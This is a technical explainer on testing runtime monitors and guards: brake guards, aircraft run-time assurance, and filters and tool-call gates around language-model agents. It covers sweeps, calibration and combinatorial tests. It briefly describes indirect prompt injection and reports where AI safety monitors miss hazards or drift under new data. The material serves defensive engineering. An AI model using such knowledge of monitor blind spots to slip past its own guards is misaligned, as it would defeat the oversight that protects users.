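# Testing the runtime monitors and guards of AI systems: sweeps, simulation, hardware tests and their limits

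## What runtime monitors are and what has to be shown about them

A runtime monitor is a component that observes a system in operation and determines whether a safety condition holds. A runtime guard is a monitor that can also block, change or stop what the system does. Engineers fit guards around aircraft controllers, driving software and, more recently, language models, mostly because nobody can check these systems completely before they go into use. Auto GCAS, a guard on F-16 fighters, takes over when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. A filter that withholds a chatbot's answer about making a poison is a comparable guard for text.

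The monitored system is the system that the monitor observes. The monitor trips when its checks indicate that the safety condition no longer holds and intervention is needed. A simpler, trusted behaviour, called the fallback, then takes over.

If a car counts as safe because the guard will stop it, the burden of proof moves to the guard, and someone has to show that it will work. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial for control engineers, puts the problem as "who checks the checker?" Adding a second guard to check the first doesn't solve the problem, because the second would need checking too. The usual solution is to keep the guard simple enough for people to verify directly. How well that works depends a great deal on what the guard has to read.

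### A brake guard

Take an invented example. A neural network drives a car, and a separate brake guard reads two numbers: the distance to the obstacle ahead and the car's speed v. It trips, and brakes as hard as it can, when

distance < v·t + v²/(2a) + m

Here t is a reaction time of 0.3 s, a is a deceleration of 6 m/s², and m is a margin of 2 m. The first term is the distance the car travels before the brakes take effect, and the second is the braking distance. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) the terms are 6 m, 33.33 m and 2 m, so the threshold, the distance at which the monitor trips, is 41.33 m. The threshold is 13.33 m at 10 m/s and 86 m at 30 m/s.

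The guard receives the distance as a 12-bit code in steps of 5 cm, with 4,096 possible values from 0 to 204.75 m. It receives the speed as a 10-bit code in steps of 0.05 m/s, with 1,024 possible values from 0 to 51.15 m/s. At 20 m/s, the guard trips at distance code 826 (41.30 m) but not at code 827 (41.35 m).

The guard is a made-up example, but its formula is standard physics. Hobbs and colleagues explain the idea behind it with a car and a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour still satisfies the rule "do not hit the wall", but no brakes could stop it in time. They therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the constraint now from the smaller set of states from which the car can keep satisfying it. In their simplified model, with a maximum deceleration of 1, the border of the smaller set lies where the distance equals v²/2. The brake guard's middle term is the same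 curve for a deceleration of 6. The other two terms allow for delay and error.

### The architecture, step by step

The most careful list of parts comes from aviation. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe the design behind an aircraft standard that they helped revise. They call the monitored system the "complex function", meaning a function that nobody has assured to certification standards. In the example, this is the neural network, which continuously sends steering and pedal commands.

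An input manager first validates the data sent to the guard, checks it for consistency and passes on only what the rest of the guard may rely on. It should reject, for example, a distance reading that jumps from 30 m to 200 m between two samples. The safety monitor then compares the behaviour of the whole vehicle, or the complex function's own output, with the threshold. A switch passes the network's commands to the brakes and steering until the monitor trips, and then passes commands from the fallback, which the standard calls the "recovery function". In the brake guard, the fallback commands full braking.

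Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched guards, which return control as soon as the dangerous condition clears, from latched guards, which keep control until a separate release condition is met, such as a set time passing or a person giving approval. An unlatched brake guard near its threshold could apply and release the brakes several times a second, so the release logic needs testing as much as the trip logic does. Other guards compute the smallest change to the command that keeps the system inside the safe set, instead of switching control. This is smoother but takes more computation.

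Every part except the complex function must meet the assurance level required for the complex function's job. If a failure in that job calls for level A, the highest in aviation, then the monitor, the switch and the fallback all need level A, but the neural network doesn't.

### From Simplex to ASTM F3269-21

The idea began as a way to make software upgrades safer. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory that rejected a proven process improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had brought down the whole process. Running several copies of the software and taking a vote would not have helped, because copies share their design errors. Voting also creates what they call the upgrade paradox, in which the remaining copies outvote an upgraded minority, while a bug in an upgraded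 majority brings down the system. Their Simplex architecture instead runs the new software with a different, dependable component on standby. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, worked through the control problems and demonstrated the design on a vapour-deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing.

Lui Sha then generalised it in a 2001 article under the slogan "using simplicity to control complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, read the article as describing a general way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha's favourite real example was the Boeing 777, which flies on a sophisticated new controller and has a backup derived from the control laws of the 747. The new controller should keep the aircraft within the range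 that the older laws can stabilise.

The name "run time assurance" came later; Nagarajan and colleagues trace its use for this framework to a 2013 study at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. ASTM, a standards body, published the first edition of F3269 in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. The second edition, F3269-21, is titled *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, the traditional approach, in which the maker documents that each component is correct before flight. Its worked examples include a machine-learning autopilot, and it also allows a human to serve as the complex function or the fallback.

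F3269-21 defines the structure of the guard but doesn't include the tests, so developers have to produce most of the evidence that it works. They derive requirements from the standard, write them into the specification of the larger system, and then verify and validate those requirements by "acceptable engineering practices". The integration of hardware and software is also outside the standard's scope.

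### Why the design appeals to people who cannot verify the AI

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives a clear example that doesn't involve AI. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program that she has proved correct and a fast one that she can't prove correct. She runs the fast one, but it can change the list only through a small verified object that can rearrange items but not add, delete or alter them. When it finishes, a quick pass down the list checks that the items are in order. If they aren't, or if a timer runs out first, the slow program sorts the list. The result is correct whatever the fast program does.

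In physical control, often nobody can tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha therefore proposes checking whether the simple controller could still recover from the state that follows the command, which is easier to determine. If it could, the command is allowed, whether or not it is correct.

The design suits neural networks because the guard's makers need no theory of what goes on inside the monitored system. According to Hobbs and colleagues, verifying the guard also gets no harder as the monitored system grows more complex. The guard limits the learned controller's authority to conditions in which the safety assumptions hold, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states explicitly that the guard's purpose is not to make the controller verifiable.

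Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that the advanced controller can operate freely only within the region where the simple fallback controller is certified safe. If the proof for the fallback is overly conservative, the guard intervenes constantly. The fallback also can't just be a second neural network, because redundant learned components are still vulnerable to correlated faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes. It has to be a different kind of controller. Hobbs and colleagues add that a guard introduces more parts that can fail and more ways to attack the system. They advise against using one wherever a simple controller would do or ordinary testing of the main controller is enough.

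### The same parts around a language model

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research, describes an AI agent as a language model connected to memory and tools. Retrieval tools fetch information, such as a web page, while execution tools change something, for example by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. A guard can be placed at several points in such a system.

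An input filter checks text before it reaches the model and blocks requests or documents that look dangerous. It has to cover text from other sources as well as the user's own words because of what Kim and colleagues describe as indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker with no direct access to the agent plants instructions in a web page that the agent later retrieves and may carry out. An output filter checks the model's answer before the user gets it. A check on tool calls sits between the model and the execution tool and allows or blocks actions such as sending an email or changing a file.

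| Role | Name in F3269-21 | Brake guard | Tool-call check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored system | Complex function | Driving network | Language model that issues calls |
| Vetting of the guard's data | Input manager | Consistency check on distance and speed | Parser that rejects malformed calls |
| Runtime monitor | Safety monitor | Stopping-distance rule | List of permitted actions, or a classifier |
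| Point of control | Switch | Brake and steering selector | Gate in front of the tool |
| Fallback | Recovery function | Full braking | Refusal, or a question to a person |

The likeness is real but easy to overstate. An input filter looks like an input manager, but the input manager protects the guard from bad data, while the input filter protects the monitored system. Some published designs do follow Simplex closely. *GURU* (2026) puts learned agents in the high-performance role and validated solvers in the verified role, with a rules engine deciding between them. Most chat applications have no verified solver to fall back on, so they refuse instead. A refusal is harmless when the user asked for a poem, but less clearly harmless when an agent has already moved half of a company's files and the guard blocks the rest.

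The larger difference is in what the monitor reads. A tester can treat a numerical rule such as "no payment above 500 euros" much like the brake guard, but a rule such as "no help with fraud" depends on meaning. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate for changes that AI agents request to cloud infrastructure. It acknowledges that the gate enforces its admission procedure, but that the judgement of what a change means remains probabilistic.

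### Four claims that the tests have to support

The statement "the guard works" combines four claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. The brake guard shows how each claim can fail on its own.

The rule must be the right one. The guard's formula assumes a dry road, but suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s². The guard trips at 41.33 m, exactly as written and without any bug, but the car travels 6 m before the brakes take effect and reaches the obstacle at almost 14 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues would class this as a validation problem ("Did we build the right system?"), separate from verification, which asks whether the system meets its requirements. Evidence that the rule is right also transfers poorly between products because, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) observes, designers have to tailor the switching rule to each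 system.

The code must implement the rule. Suppose the programmer stores the square of the speed code in an unsigned 16-bit variable, which has a maximum of 65,535. At 20 m/s the speed code is 400 and its square is 160,000. The variable wraps round to 28,928, the computed braking distance shrinks from 33.33 m to about 6 m, and the threshold drops to 14 m. Below 12.8 m/s the square fits and the guard works correctly, so a week of tests at town speeds would not reveal the fault. Testers can find such faults by trying inputs, and for small guards engineers can also prove the switching logic correct.

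The guard must act in time. The formula allows 0.3 s from when the obstacle comes into range to when the brakes engage, which has to cover sensing, computation, the message to the brakes and the build-up of pressure. If the real figure is 0.5 s, a car moving at 20 m/s travels 4 m further before it starts to brake. That exceeds the 2 m margin by 2 m, so the car hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s. The delay arises in the hardware, so reading the source code will not reveal it. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021), on insulin pumps, measures two intervals: time-to-hazard, from the fault to the resulting harm, and what it calls reaction time, from the alert to the harm. A monitor with a reaction time of zero is useless even if it detects every hazard, because the alert leaves no time to prevent the harm.

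Finally, the fallback must bring the system to a safe state where it can stay, without breaking another safety rule on the way. A car can stop, although Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) mention in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* that some self-driving test cars get hit from behind when they brake hard. For a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in flight, Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circle that it can safely keep flying.

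Sha's list of what to verify includes timeliness, the correct working of the simple component under every fault the designers have assumed, and protection, which means that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the guard. All four claims depend on protection. If the driving network shares a processor with the brake guard and can overwrite its memory, evidence about the guard's code may no longer apply to the code that is running.

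### Measuring the errors

A missed detection is a hazardous case in which the monitor does not trip. A false alarm is a trip in a safe case. Neither measure captures a third outcome, in which the monitor trips and the car crashes anyway. Terrosi and colleagues therefore define monitor coverage as the number of crashes that the guard prevented, divided by the number that would have happened without it.

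Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 test drives would end in a crash without the brake guard. The guard trips in 47 of those drives and prevents 45 crashes, so it has 3 missed detections and a coverage of 90%. In the other 2 drives, it detects the danger too late or handles it badly. If the guard also trips in 19 of the 950 safe drives, its false alarm rate is 2%, but nearly three in ten of its 66 interventions are unnecessary, which drivers will notice.

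Other papers group the same events differently. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) measures safety gain (the hazard that the monitor removes), residual hazard (the hazard that remains) and availability cost (the useful work lost to the monitor). Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unguarded system. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) expresses these measures for a camera-based landing system as the shares of dangerous images caught, dangerous images missed and safe images rejected.

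Reducing one kind of error increases the other. Widening the margin from 2 m to 10 m would avert more crashes but annoy more drivers. Which error matters more depends on the setting. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors, where a needless reopening does little harm, with Auto GCAS, whose pilots might switch it off after a single false alarm. Whether an alert counts as false also depends on timing. Terrosi and colleagues counted any alert more than two seconds before a crash as a false alarm, and a different cut-off would have given the same monitor a different score.

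Nagarajan and colleagues use "coverage" differently, to mean the operating points at which both a suitable monitor and a suitable fallback exist. Where either is missing, the designer must supply it or forbid operation there. Terrosi and colleagues argue that a monitor's coverage in the usual sense depends on the system it monitors, because a retrained controller produces a different mix of hazards, perhaps with more of the kind that the guard handles badly. Hobbs and colleagues claim that nobody needs to verify the guard again when the controller changes, but they are talking about a different kind of guard. The mix of hazards makes no difference to a guard that provably handles every state in its safe set, as long as the model behind the proof matches the real car, but it determines the coverage of a guard whose sensor overlooks some obstacles.

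To count any of these errors, a tester needs a test oracle, which is a way to know the right answer for each case. The oracle for the brake guard's code is simple. A second program evaluates the formula in exact arithmetic, and the tester compares the two results. The oracle for the rule itself is the physical outcome, whether the car stopped in time. A filter that reads language has an open input space, meaning that there is no complete list of possible inputs or no complete rule for the right response. Its oracle is usually a person's label or another model's output, and when the filter disagrees with it, either one may be wrong.

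## Exhaustive sweeps of inputs and thresholds

An input sweep holds a guard's threshold fixed, steps through every value its inputs can take, and checks each decision. This shows whether the code implements the rule. A threshold sweep runs the guard on a fixed set of recorded cases at every useful threshold setting and counts the errors at each. Engineers call both sweeps exhaustive, but a threshold sweep covers only the recorded cases and can't establish how the guard will decide any other case.

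### Sweeping the brake guard

The brake guard's 12-bit distance code and 10-bit speed code have 2²² = 4,194,304 possible pairs of values. At a million tests a second, comparing the guard's decision with the oracle's for every pair takes about 4 seconds.

The oracle should not be a copy of the guard's own arithmetic. Write the distance as d steps of 5 cm and the speed as s steps of 0.05 m/s, multiply both sides of the rule by 4,800, and the fractions disappear. The guard must trip exactly when

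240·d < s² + 72·s + 9,600

At 20 m/s, s is 400 and the right-hand side is 198,400. At distance code 826 the left-hand side is 198,240, so the guard must trip. At code 827 it is 198,480, so the guard must not trip. A language with integers of unlimited size can evaluate the comparison without rounding or overflow.

Almost any test would catch a comparison sign written the wrong way round, because the guard would brake on open roads and ignore obstacles. Writing ≤ instead of < is harder to catch, because the decision changes only where the two sides are equal. That happens at 32 of the 4,194,304 pairs, including 30 m/s at 86.00 m, and ten thousand random tests would have about a 7% chance of hitting any of them. These 32 pairs are also the only ones where the tiny rounding errors of double-precision arithmetic could flip the decision, since the two sides of the original formula differ by at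 least 0.2 mm everywhere else.

Braking at 86.00 m instead of 85.95 m does no harm, of course. Other faults of the same family do more:

- **Coarse rounding.** At 20 m/s the threshold works out at 826.67 distance codes. If the programmer stores it as a whole number and rounds down to 826, the guard fails to trip at code 826. The sweep reports 920 such mismatches, one for each speed at which the threshold is within range and not a whole number.
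- **Overflow.** With the 16-bit variable from the previous section, the guard at 20 m/s ignores every obstacle from code 281 to code 826, which is 546 wrong decisions at that speed alone.
- **Units.** If the code treats the speed steps as 0.05 km/h, a car at 20 m/s appears to be doing 5.6 m/s, and the threshold falls from 41.33 m to about 6.2 m.

The sweep exposes the unit error only if the oracle uses the correct units. If one person misreads the sensor's data sheet and then writes both the oracle and the program under test, their outputs will match on all 4,194,304 pairs even though both programs are wrong. This is a reason to have someone else write the oracle from the original documents.

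A sweep can find no faults even when the requirement itself is questionable. At speed codes of 952 and above (47.6 m/s, or about 171 km/h), the threshold exceeds 204.75 m, the largest distance the guard can represent. The guard therefore trips at every distance, including on an empty road if the sensor reports its maximum when it detects nothing. The sweep counts no fault because the oracle follows the same rule, so a person has to look at a plot of the decisions and judge whether this behaviour is intended.

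### How fast the number of cases grows

Suppose the designers add a third input, a 12-bit estimate of the road's grip, to deal with the wet road. The sweep now covers 2³⁴ cases, about 17 billion, and takes 4.8 hours, which is still reasonable for an overnight run. With a fourth input of the same size, it would take more than two years.

Memory enlarges an exhaustive sweep even more than extra inputs do. Sensors sometimes deliver a single bad reading, so designers might make the original two-input guard brake only after three consecutive samples meet the trip condition. The decision then depends on the last three pairs of inputs, which total 66 bits. Testing all 2⁶⁶ possible histories at a million per second would take more than two million years.

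Almost all of that work would be repetition. The guard consists of a comparator, which turns each pair of codes into a yes or no, and a small state machine, which counts consecutive yeses. The counter needs four states, for zero, one, two, and three or more. A yes moves it up by one until it reaches the last state, and a no returns it to zero. Four states with two possible inputs each make eight transitions. The tester can cover every possible history with 4,194,312 tests by sweeping the comparator over its 4,194,304 pairs and checking the eight transitions.

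This works only if the parts are separate. The comparator's output must depend only on the current pair, and the state machine must read only that output. Every output must reach the state machine once and in order, the counter must start in a known state, and no other software may write to its memory. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* makes the general point that a guarantee about one component carries over to the whole system only if the rest of the system satisfies the assumptions behind it.

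A programmer can easily break these conditions by accident. To save time, they might recompute the braking distance only when the speed has risen since the last sample, forgetting that the speed can also fall. The code would pass a sweep through the speeds in ascending order, because the speed never falls during the test. On the road, a car that slows from 30 m/s to 10 m/s would keep using the braking distance for 30 m/s and brake for obstacles that are still far away. Running the sweep again in a shuffled order would expose this fault. To rule out hidden memory, someone has to read the code or prove that it has none.

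Testing only the eight transitions also assumes that the counter can hold only four values. If the program stores it in a byte, it can hold 256. If the programmer also forgot to stop the count at three, the byte wraps round to zero after 256 consecutive yeses, and the guard releases the brakes with the obstacle still ahead. Testing all 256 values with both inputs takes 512 tests instead of 8 and finds the fault.

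When a guard has too many inputs to sweep exhaustively and cannot be cleanly split into parts, testers use formal proof or t-way testing, which covers every combination of values within small groups of inputs. Nobody can list every possible input to a guard that reads images or sentences, so testers cannot sweep them all.

### Testing every 32-bit number

Programmers already run sweeps a thousand times larger than the brake guard's. A single-precision (32-bit) floating-point number has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible bit patterns, and Rust's test suite includes a generator that steps through all of them. According to a comment in the code, the test takes about an hour and is infeasible for any larger type. That is about 1.2 million tests a second, close to the rate assumed for the brake guard. A 64-bit number has 2³² times as many patterns, so the same test would take about 490,000 years.

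Whether a function can be tested exhaustively depends on the total number of input bits, however many inputs they are divided among. LLVM's *math.h*, the documentation of a mathematical library from a widely used compiler project, reports exhaustive tests for functions with one single-precision input and for a function with two half-precision inputs, both of which have 32 input bits in total. For larger input spaces, the developers typically run 2³² samples and label the test "randomized". *Inexactness and Correction of Floating-Point Reciprocal, Division and Square Root* (2024) describes a test that combined a wide input with a narrow one. It covered every single-precision value between 1 and 2 with each of eight possible errors in the starting estimate, or roughly 67 million cases.

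These sweeps find faults that decades of ordinary use had not exposed. *RLIBM-32* (2021) checked standard functions on all 32-bit inputs and found that several in glibc, the C library of most Linux systems, gave wrongly rounded results for several million inputs, or roughly one in a thousand. Most of these errors would be in the last digit. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision* (Gladman, Innocente and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 libraries and found much larger errors in some less common functions. For the logarithm of the gamma function, several libraries were off by millions of units in the last place at their worst input.

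For functions with one single-precision input, Gladman and colleagues could state the largest error because they had tested every input. Functions with two inputs have up to 2⁶⁴ input pairs, so they could only search for bad cases and report the worst one they found. The true maximum may be higher. The same distinction matters when reading a test report on a guard, which may give the true worst case or only the worst one found.

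Their work also supports the advice about oracles. Several libraries had the same largest error at the same input, probably because they share code. A tester who checked one of these libraries against another would have found the same wrong answer in both. Gladman and colleagues compared every library with GNU MPFR, a separate library that calculates to higher precision.

A sweep of all inputs can still miss errors that depend on the processor or its settings. Gladman and colleagues warn that the same library may give different results on different processors, because it picks different code for each or because the chips implement some instructions differently. Results can also depend on the rounding mode, which is a processor setting. One function in a library from the chip maker AMD was correct for every input under normal rounding. When the processor was set to round towards zero, however,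 the function returned exactly 1 for an input near 9, where the right answer was the next representable number below 1. The processor and its settings are therefore extra inputs, and a sweep of the brake guard on a laptop covers only that laptop's processor and the settings used.

Even the limits of the loop need checking. LLVM's *Exhaustive test for exp2f* tests the function 2ˣ in every rounding mode. A comment in the code gives the negative range as minus infinity to zero, but the constant beneath it starts the range at −2⁻³¹, so the test skips about 805 million bit patterns closer to zero. The gap is probably harmless, since 2ˣ is almost exactly 1 there, but comparing the number of cases run with the number expected would have revealed it.

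This is a reason for guard designers to keep the inputs narrow. If the sensors deliver distance and speed as 32-bit floating-point numbers, the comparator has 64 bits of input, which is too many to sweep. If the guard first converts each number to a short code, the tester can sweep the two conversions separately in about two and a half hours, and then the comparator in 4 seconds. The conversions should round distances down and speeds up, which errs towards safety but makes the guard trip slightly earlier.

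### Sweeping the threshold

The brake guard calculates its threshold from physics, but many monitors have no such formula. Suppose a camera-based monitor scores each short video clip for how likely a collision is, and trips when the score reaches a threshold. Someone has to choose the threshold, usually by trying different values on recorded clips for which the right answer is known.

There are fewer settings to try than it seems. In an invented example, a monitor scores 20 hazardous clips and 100 safe ones, and it can return only five different scores. Eight hazardous clips score 0.9, six score 0.7, three score 0.5, two score 0.3 and one scores 0.1. No safe clips score 0.9, two score 0.7, eight score 0.5, thirty score 0.3 and sixty score 0.1.

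| Trips at a score of | Missed detections (of 20) | False alarms (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100 |

A threshold of 0.6 or 0.51 gives the same decisions as 0.7, because no clip scores in between. In general, n distinct scores give at most n + 1 operating points (settings that produce different decisions), one for each score and one at which the monitor never trips. The six rows therefore cover every operating point for these clips, but not every possible input, because the clips are a tiny sample of what a camera might record.

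A threshold sweep takes little compute because the monitor has to score each case only once. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), which studies a guard that steers a language model's output as the model writes, records the lowest safety value reached in each example. That value determines whether the guard would have stepped in at any given threshold. But a recording can't show what would have happened afterwards. If a guard brakes a car, for example, the rest of the drive changes, so a sweep on recorded drives can count how often the guard would have braked but gives little evidence of how many crashes it would have prevented.

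Some monitors offer very few operating points. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, asked two older language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, for the probability that an email was phishing. Across 39,935 emails, Claude returned only 11 different values and GPT-4o returned 10. BERT, a much smaller model they trained for the task, returned 1,176. With so few values, a small change in the target can change the errors a lot or not at all. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because the threshold still falls between the same two neighbouring scores. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o with some randomness switched on raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105 and the share of bad emails caught from 28.5% to 73.2%, while false alarms stayed at about 0.5%.

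### Why the chosen threshold needs fresh data

A designer who can tolerate 2% false alarms would pick 0.7 from the table. But she would be picking it for its results on these clips, which may be partly luck. Even without that bias, 2 false alarms in 100 safe clips is weak evidence, because a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%.

Bista and colleagues measured the effect on emails. They chose thresholds on one set, aiming for at most 1% false alarms, then tested them on another set from the same collection. BERT stayed within the target at 0.8%, but GPT-4o reached 1.5% and Claude 4.0%. If a system received 50,000 emails a day, nearly all of them legitimate, it would wrongly flag roughly 2,000 at Claude's rate, instead of 500 at the target rate.

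The gap can widen when the new data differ in kind from the calibration data. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested guards that judge AI agents' replies by their similarity to other text. The calibrated threshold flagged none of the 192 harmless replies from each of two models. On new request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (35.9%). The stricter threshold had also reduced useful detections for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1. Templates and formats changed together, so the experiment does not show which of them caused the additional false alerts.

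There may be no single threshold that works well on every dataset. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), the best threshold for one detector of malicious prompts ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Compared with each dataset's best threshold, the usual default of 0.5 lowered F1 (a score that combines precision with the share of attacks caught) by less than one percentage point on two datasets but by 17 points on another.

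The designer needs at least two sets of cases beyond those used to train the monitor, one to choose the threshold and another to measure the monitor's errors. If she adjusts the threshold after seeing the results on the second set, she has used that set to choose the threshold too, and it no longer gives an independent measure of the errors.

### What statistical calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration is a family of methods that set a threshold with a stated limit on one kind of error. To limit false alarms, the designer collects n safe cases that played no part in building the monitor and scores them all. When a new case arrives, she calculates

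p = (1 + the number of calibration cases that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

and the monitor trips if p is no greater than the target rate. The reasoning is about ranks. If the new case is safe and comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 5%, the monitor trips only if the new case is among the top five of 100, and a safe case has at most a 5% chance of that.

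On the 100 safe clips in the table, with a target of 2%, a new clip that scores 0.7 gets p = 3/101, or 3.0%, so the monitor doesn't trip. A clip that scores 0.9 gets 1/101, or 1.0%, so the monitor trips. The method therefore sets the threshold at 0.9 instead of the 0.7 read directly from the table, and missed detections double from 6 to 12. Bista and colleagues found a similar tradeoff. Conformal calibration lowered Claude's false alarms from 4.0% to 0.8%, but it also lowered the share of bad emails Claude caught from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o's share fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, which they considered too low to deploy.

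The same method can limit missed detections if the designer calibrates on hazardous cases. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, did this for a guard in a simulated maze, where a learned planner steers a ball and the guard brakes it before it hits something. They took 598 hazardous actions and set the threshold at the 11th-lowest score, which limited the chance of accepting a new hazard to 2%. The limit holds for any scorer, but with a bad one the guard refuses more safe actions. A limit of 2% requires at least 49 hazardous cases, and a limit of one in a million requires 999,999.

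The guarantee assumes that nobody adjusts the scorer after seeing the calibration cases, and that those cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists ways to lose exchangeability: hand-picked test cases, an update to the system after calibration, and an adversary who chooses inputs after seeing the calibration set, which happens daily to guards on public chatbots.

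Even where both assumptions hold, the limit is an average over all hazards, so a guard can meet it while missing a much larger share of one kind of hazard. Mootz and colleagues put a block at a random place in the maze, visible only to the camera. One of their guards accepted 1.8% of all hazards, in line with the 2% limit, but 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. It worked from a compressed version of the image that had lost the block. They then built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same push was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The guard gave the same answer to both scenes in every pair. A guard with its own image encoder, trained on safety labels, missed 2.9% of the block hazards and refused about half as many safe actions. Both guards missed about 2% of hazards overall, so a buyer could not have chosen between them on that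 rate alone.

The limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so the false alarm rate with a designer's one set may exceed it. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a stronger bound, which holds for the actual calibration set with a chosen confidence. The false alarm rate is then at most the target plus √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), where m is the number of safe calibration cases and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 1,000 cases and δ = 5%, the added term is 4.3 percentage points, so a target of 1% gives a bound of 5.3%. With 100,000 cases, the bound falls to about 1.4%.

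Limiting false alarms does not limit missed detections. A designer who needs to limit both can use learn-then-test, as *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does for a monitor that predicts when a robot will fail. The method tests each candidate threshold statistically against both targets and accepts only those that pass. If none passes, it abstains from choosing one. On the invented clips, no row has both error rates at 10% or below, so meeting those targets would require a better monitor.

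Thresholds sometimes still work on new data. *CARE* (2026), on a safety layer for medical summaries, moved thresholds between datasets in 20 ways. The violation rate stayed within its 15% target in 19 of them and reached 15.5% in the other. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) kept its error rate below 5% in all eight transfers, but in one of them the system handled only 4.3% of cases itself and deferred the rest. In Bista and colleagues' emails, BERT's false alarm rate rose to 2.1%, above the 1% target, when the legitimate mail came from a different source. Much of the safety in the first two results came from thresholds that were stricter than necessary, and nobody can rely on having that extra margin in advance.

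### Evidence or guarantee

In October 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* argued that calibrated thresholds "do not constitute formal guarantees" and should count as empirical evidence about how a system operates. It proposed using formal verification to establish the monitor's logic and the safety constraints, and testing near known failures to find the numbers that no specification contains, such as how much uncertainty is too much. The calibrated numbers complement the verified constraints but should never replace them.

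Conformal calibration has a formal proof, but the proof assumes that the cases are exchangeable. It can't establish that next winter's roads will resemble last summer's recordings, so the conclusion about the deployed guard can be no firmer than that assumption. The paper's label therefore seems right even for the methods with proofs.

This also applies to the brake guard. Somebody would have to measure its reaction time and deceleration on real cars, and its margin is a judgement about how far off those measurements could be.

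## Combinatorial tests and formal proof when enumeration takes too long

Nuclear regulation has a strict definition of a complete test. A reactor's protection system usually runs as several redundant copies, and if every copy contains the same software flaw, one event can disable them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In 2016, guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let applicants disregard this risk if a system was "testable". The system had to be simple enough for them to test every possible combination of inputs and every possible sequence of device states, and verify all the outputs. *Realization of an Automated T-way Combinatorial Software Testing Approach* (Elks, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) quotes this definition and adds that the method "has never proven to be practical" for a typical device.

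The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the ninth revision of the guidance, includes the demand in a longer list instead of stating it in one sentence. Testing should cover every combination and every sequence of inputs, except unused inputs that the system can force to a safe state. It should also cover the whole range of any analog input and some values beyond it, every executable path through the logic, and every transition between operating modes. The tested system must accurately represent the one the plant will install.

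The brake guard's two-input comparator meets the first of these demands in 4 seconds. A tester can't try every sequence on the version that counts three consecutive samples, because a sequence can be any length. Testing the eight transitions of its counter covers all sequences only when combined with an argument about how the code is built. Analog inputs raise a similar problem because a voltage has infinitely many values. A tester can cover them exhaustively only after a converter has turned the voltage into one of a finite set of codes.

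The NRC acknowledges that only a few relatively simple digital systems can be fully tested. Its guidance is for reviewers, and applicants may propose other ways to comply with the regulations. Reviewers also judge test methods case by case, so applicants can argue that a smaller set of tests is enough.

### Choosing cases that stand for the rest

Bounded exhaustive testing covers every case in a reduced set that stands for the full set. Its key assumption, according to Elks and colleagues, is that the reduction preserves the properties of the original set. Testers usually reduce the set in three ways. They group inputs that the program should treat alike into equivalence classes and test a few from each. They pick boundary values, at and just beside the points where behaviour should change. They also use covering arrays, which are lists of tests that include every combination of values for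 each small group of input variables.

The faults that a combinatorial test finds depend on the values chosen for each input. Suppose a tester of the brake guard takes the two lowest, a middle and the two highest codes for each input. That gives distance codes 0, 1, 2,048, 4,094 and 4,095, and speed codes 0, 1, 512, 1,022 and 1,023. All 25 combinations take almost no time to run, and they expose the overflow and the unit error from the previous section. They miss the coarse rounding and the ≤ written in place of <, because both faults change the decision only right at the threshold, and the threshold moves with speed.

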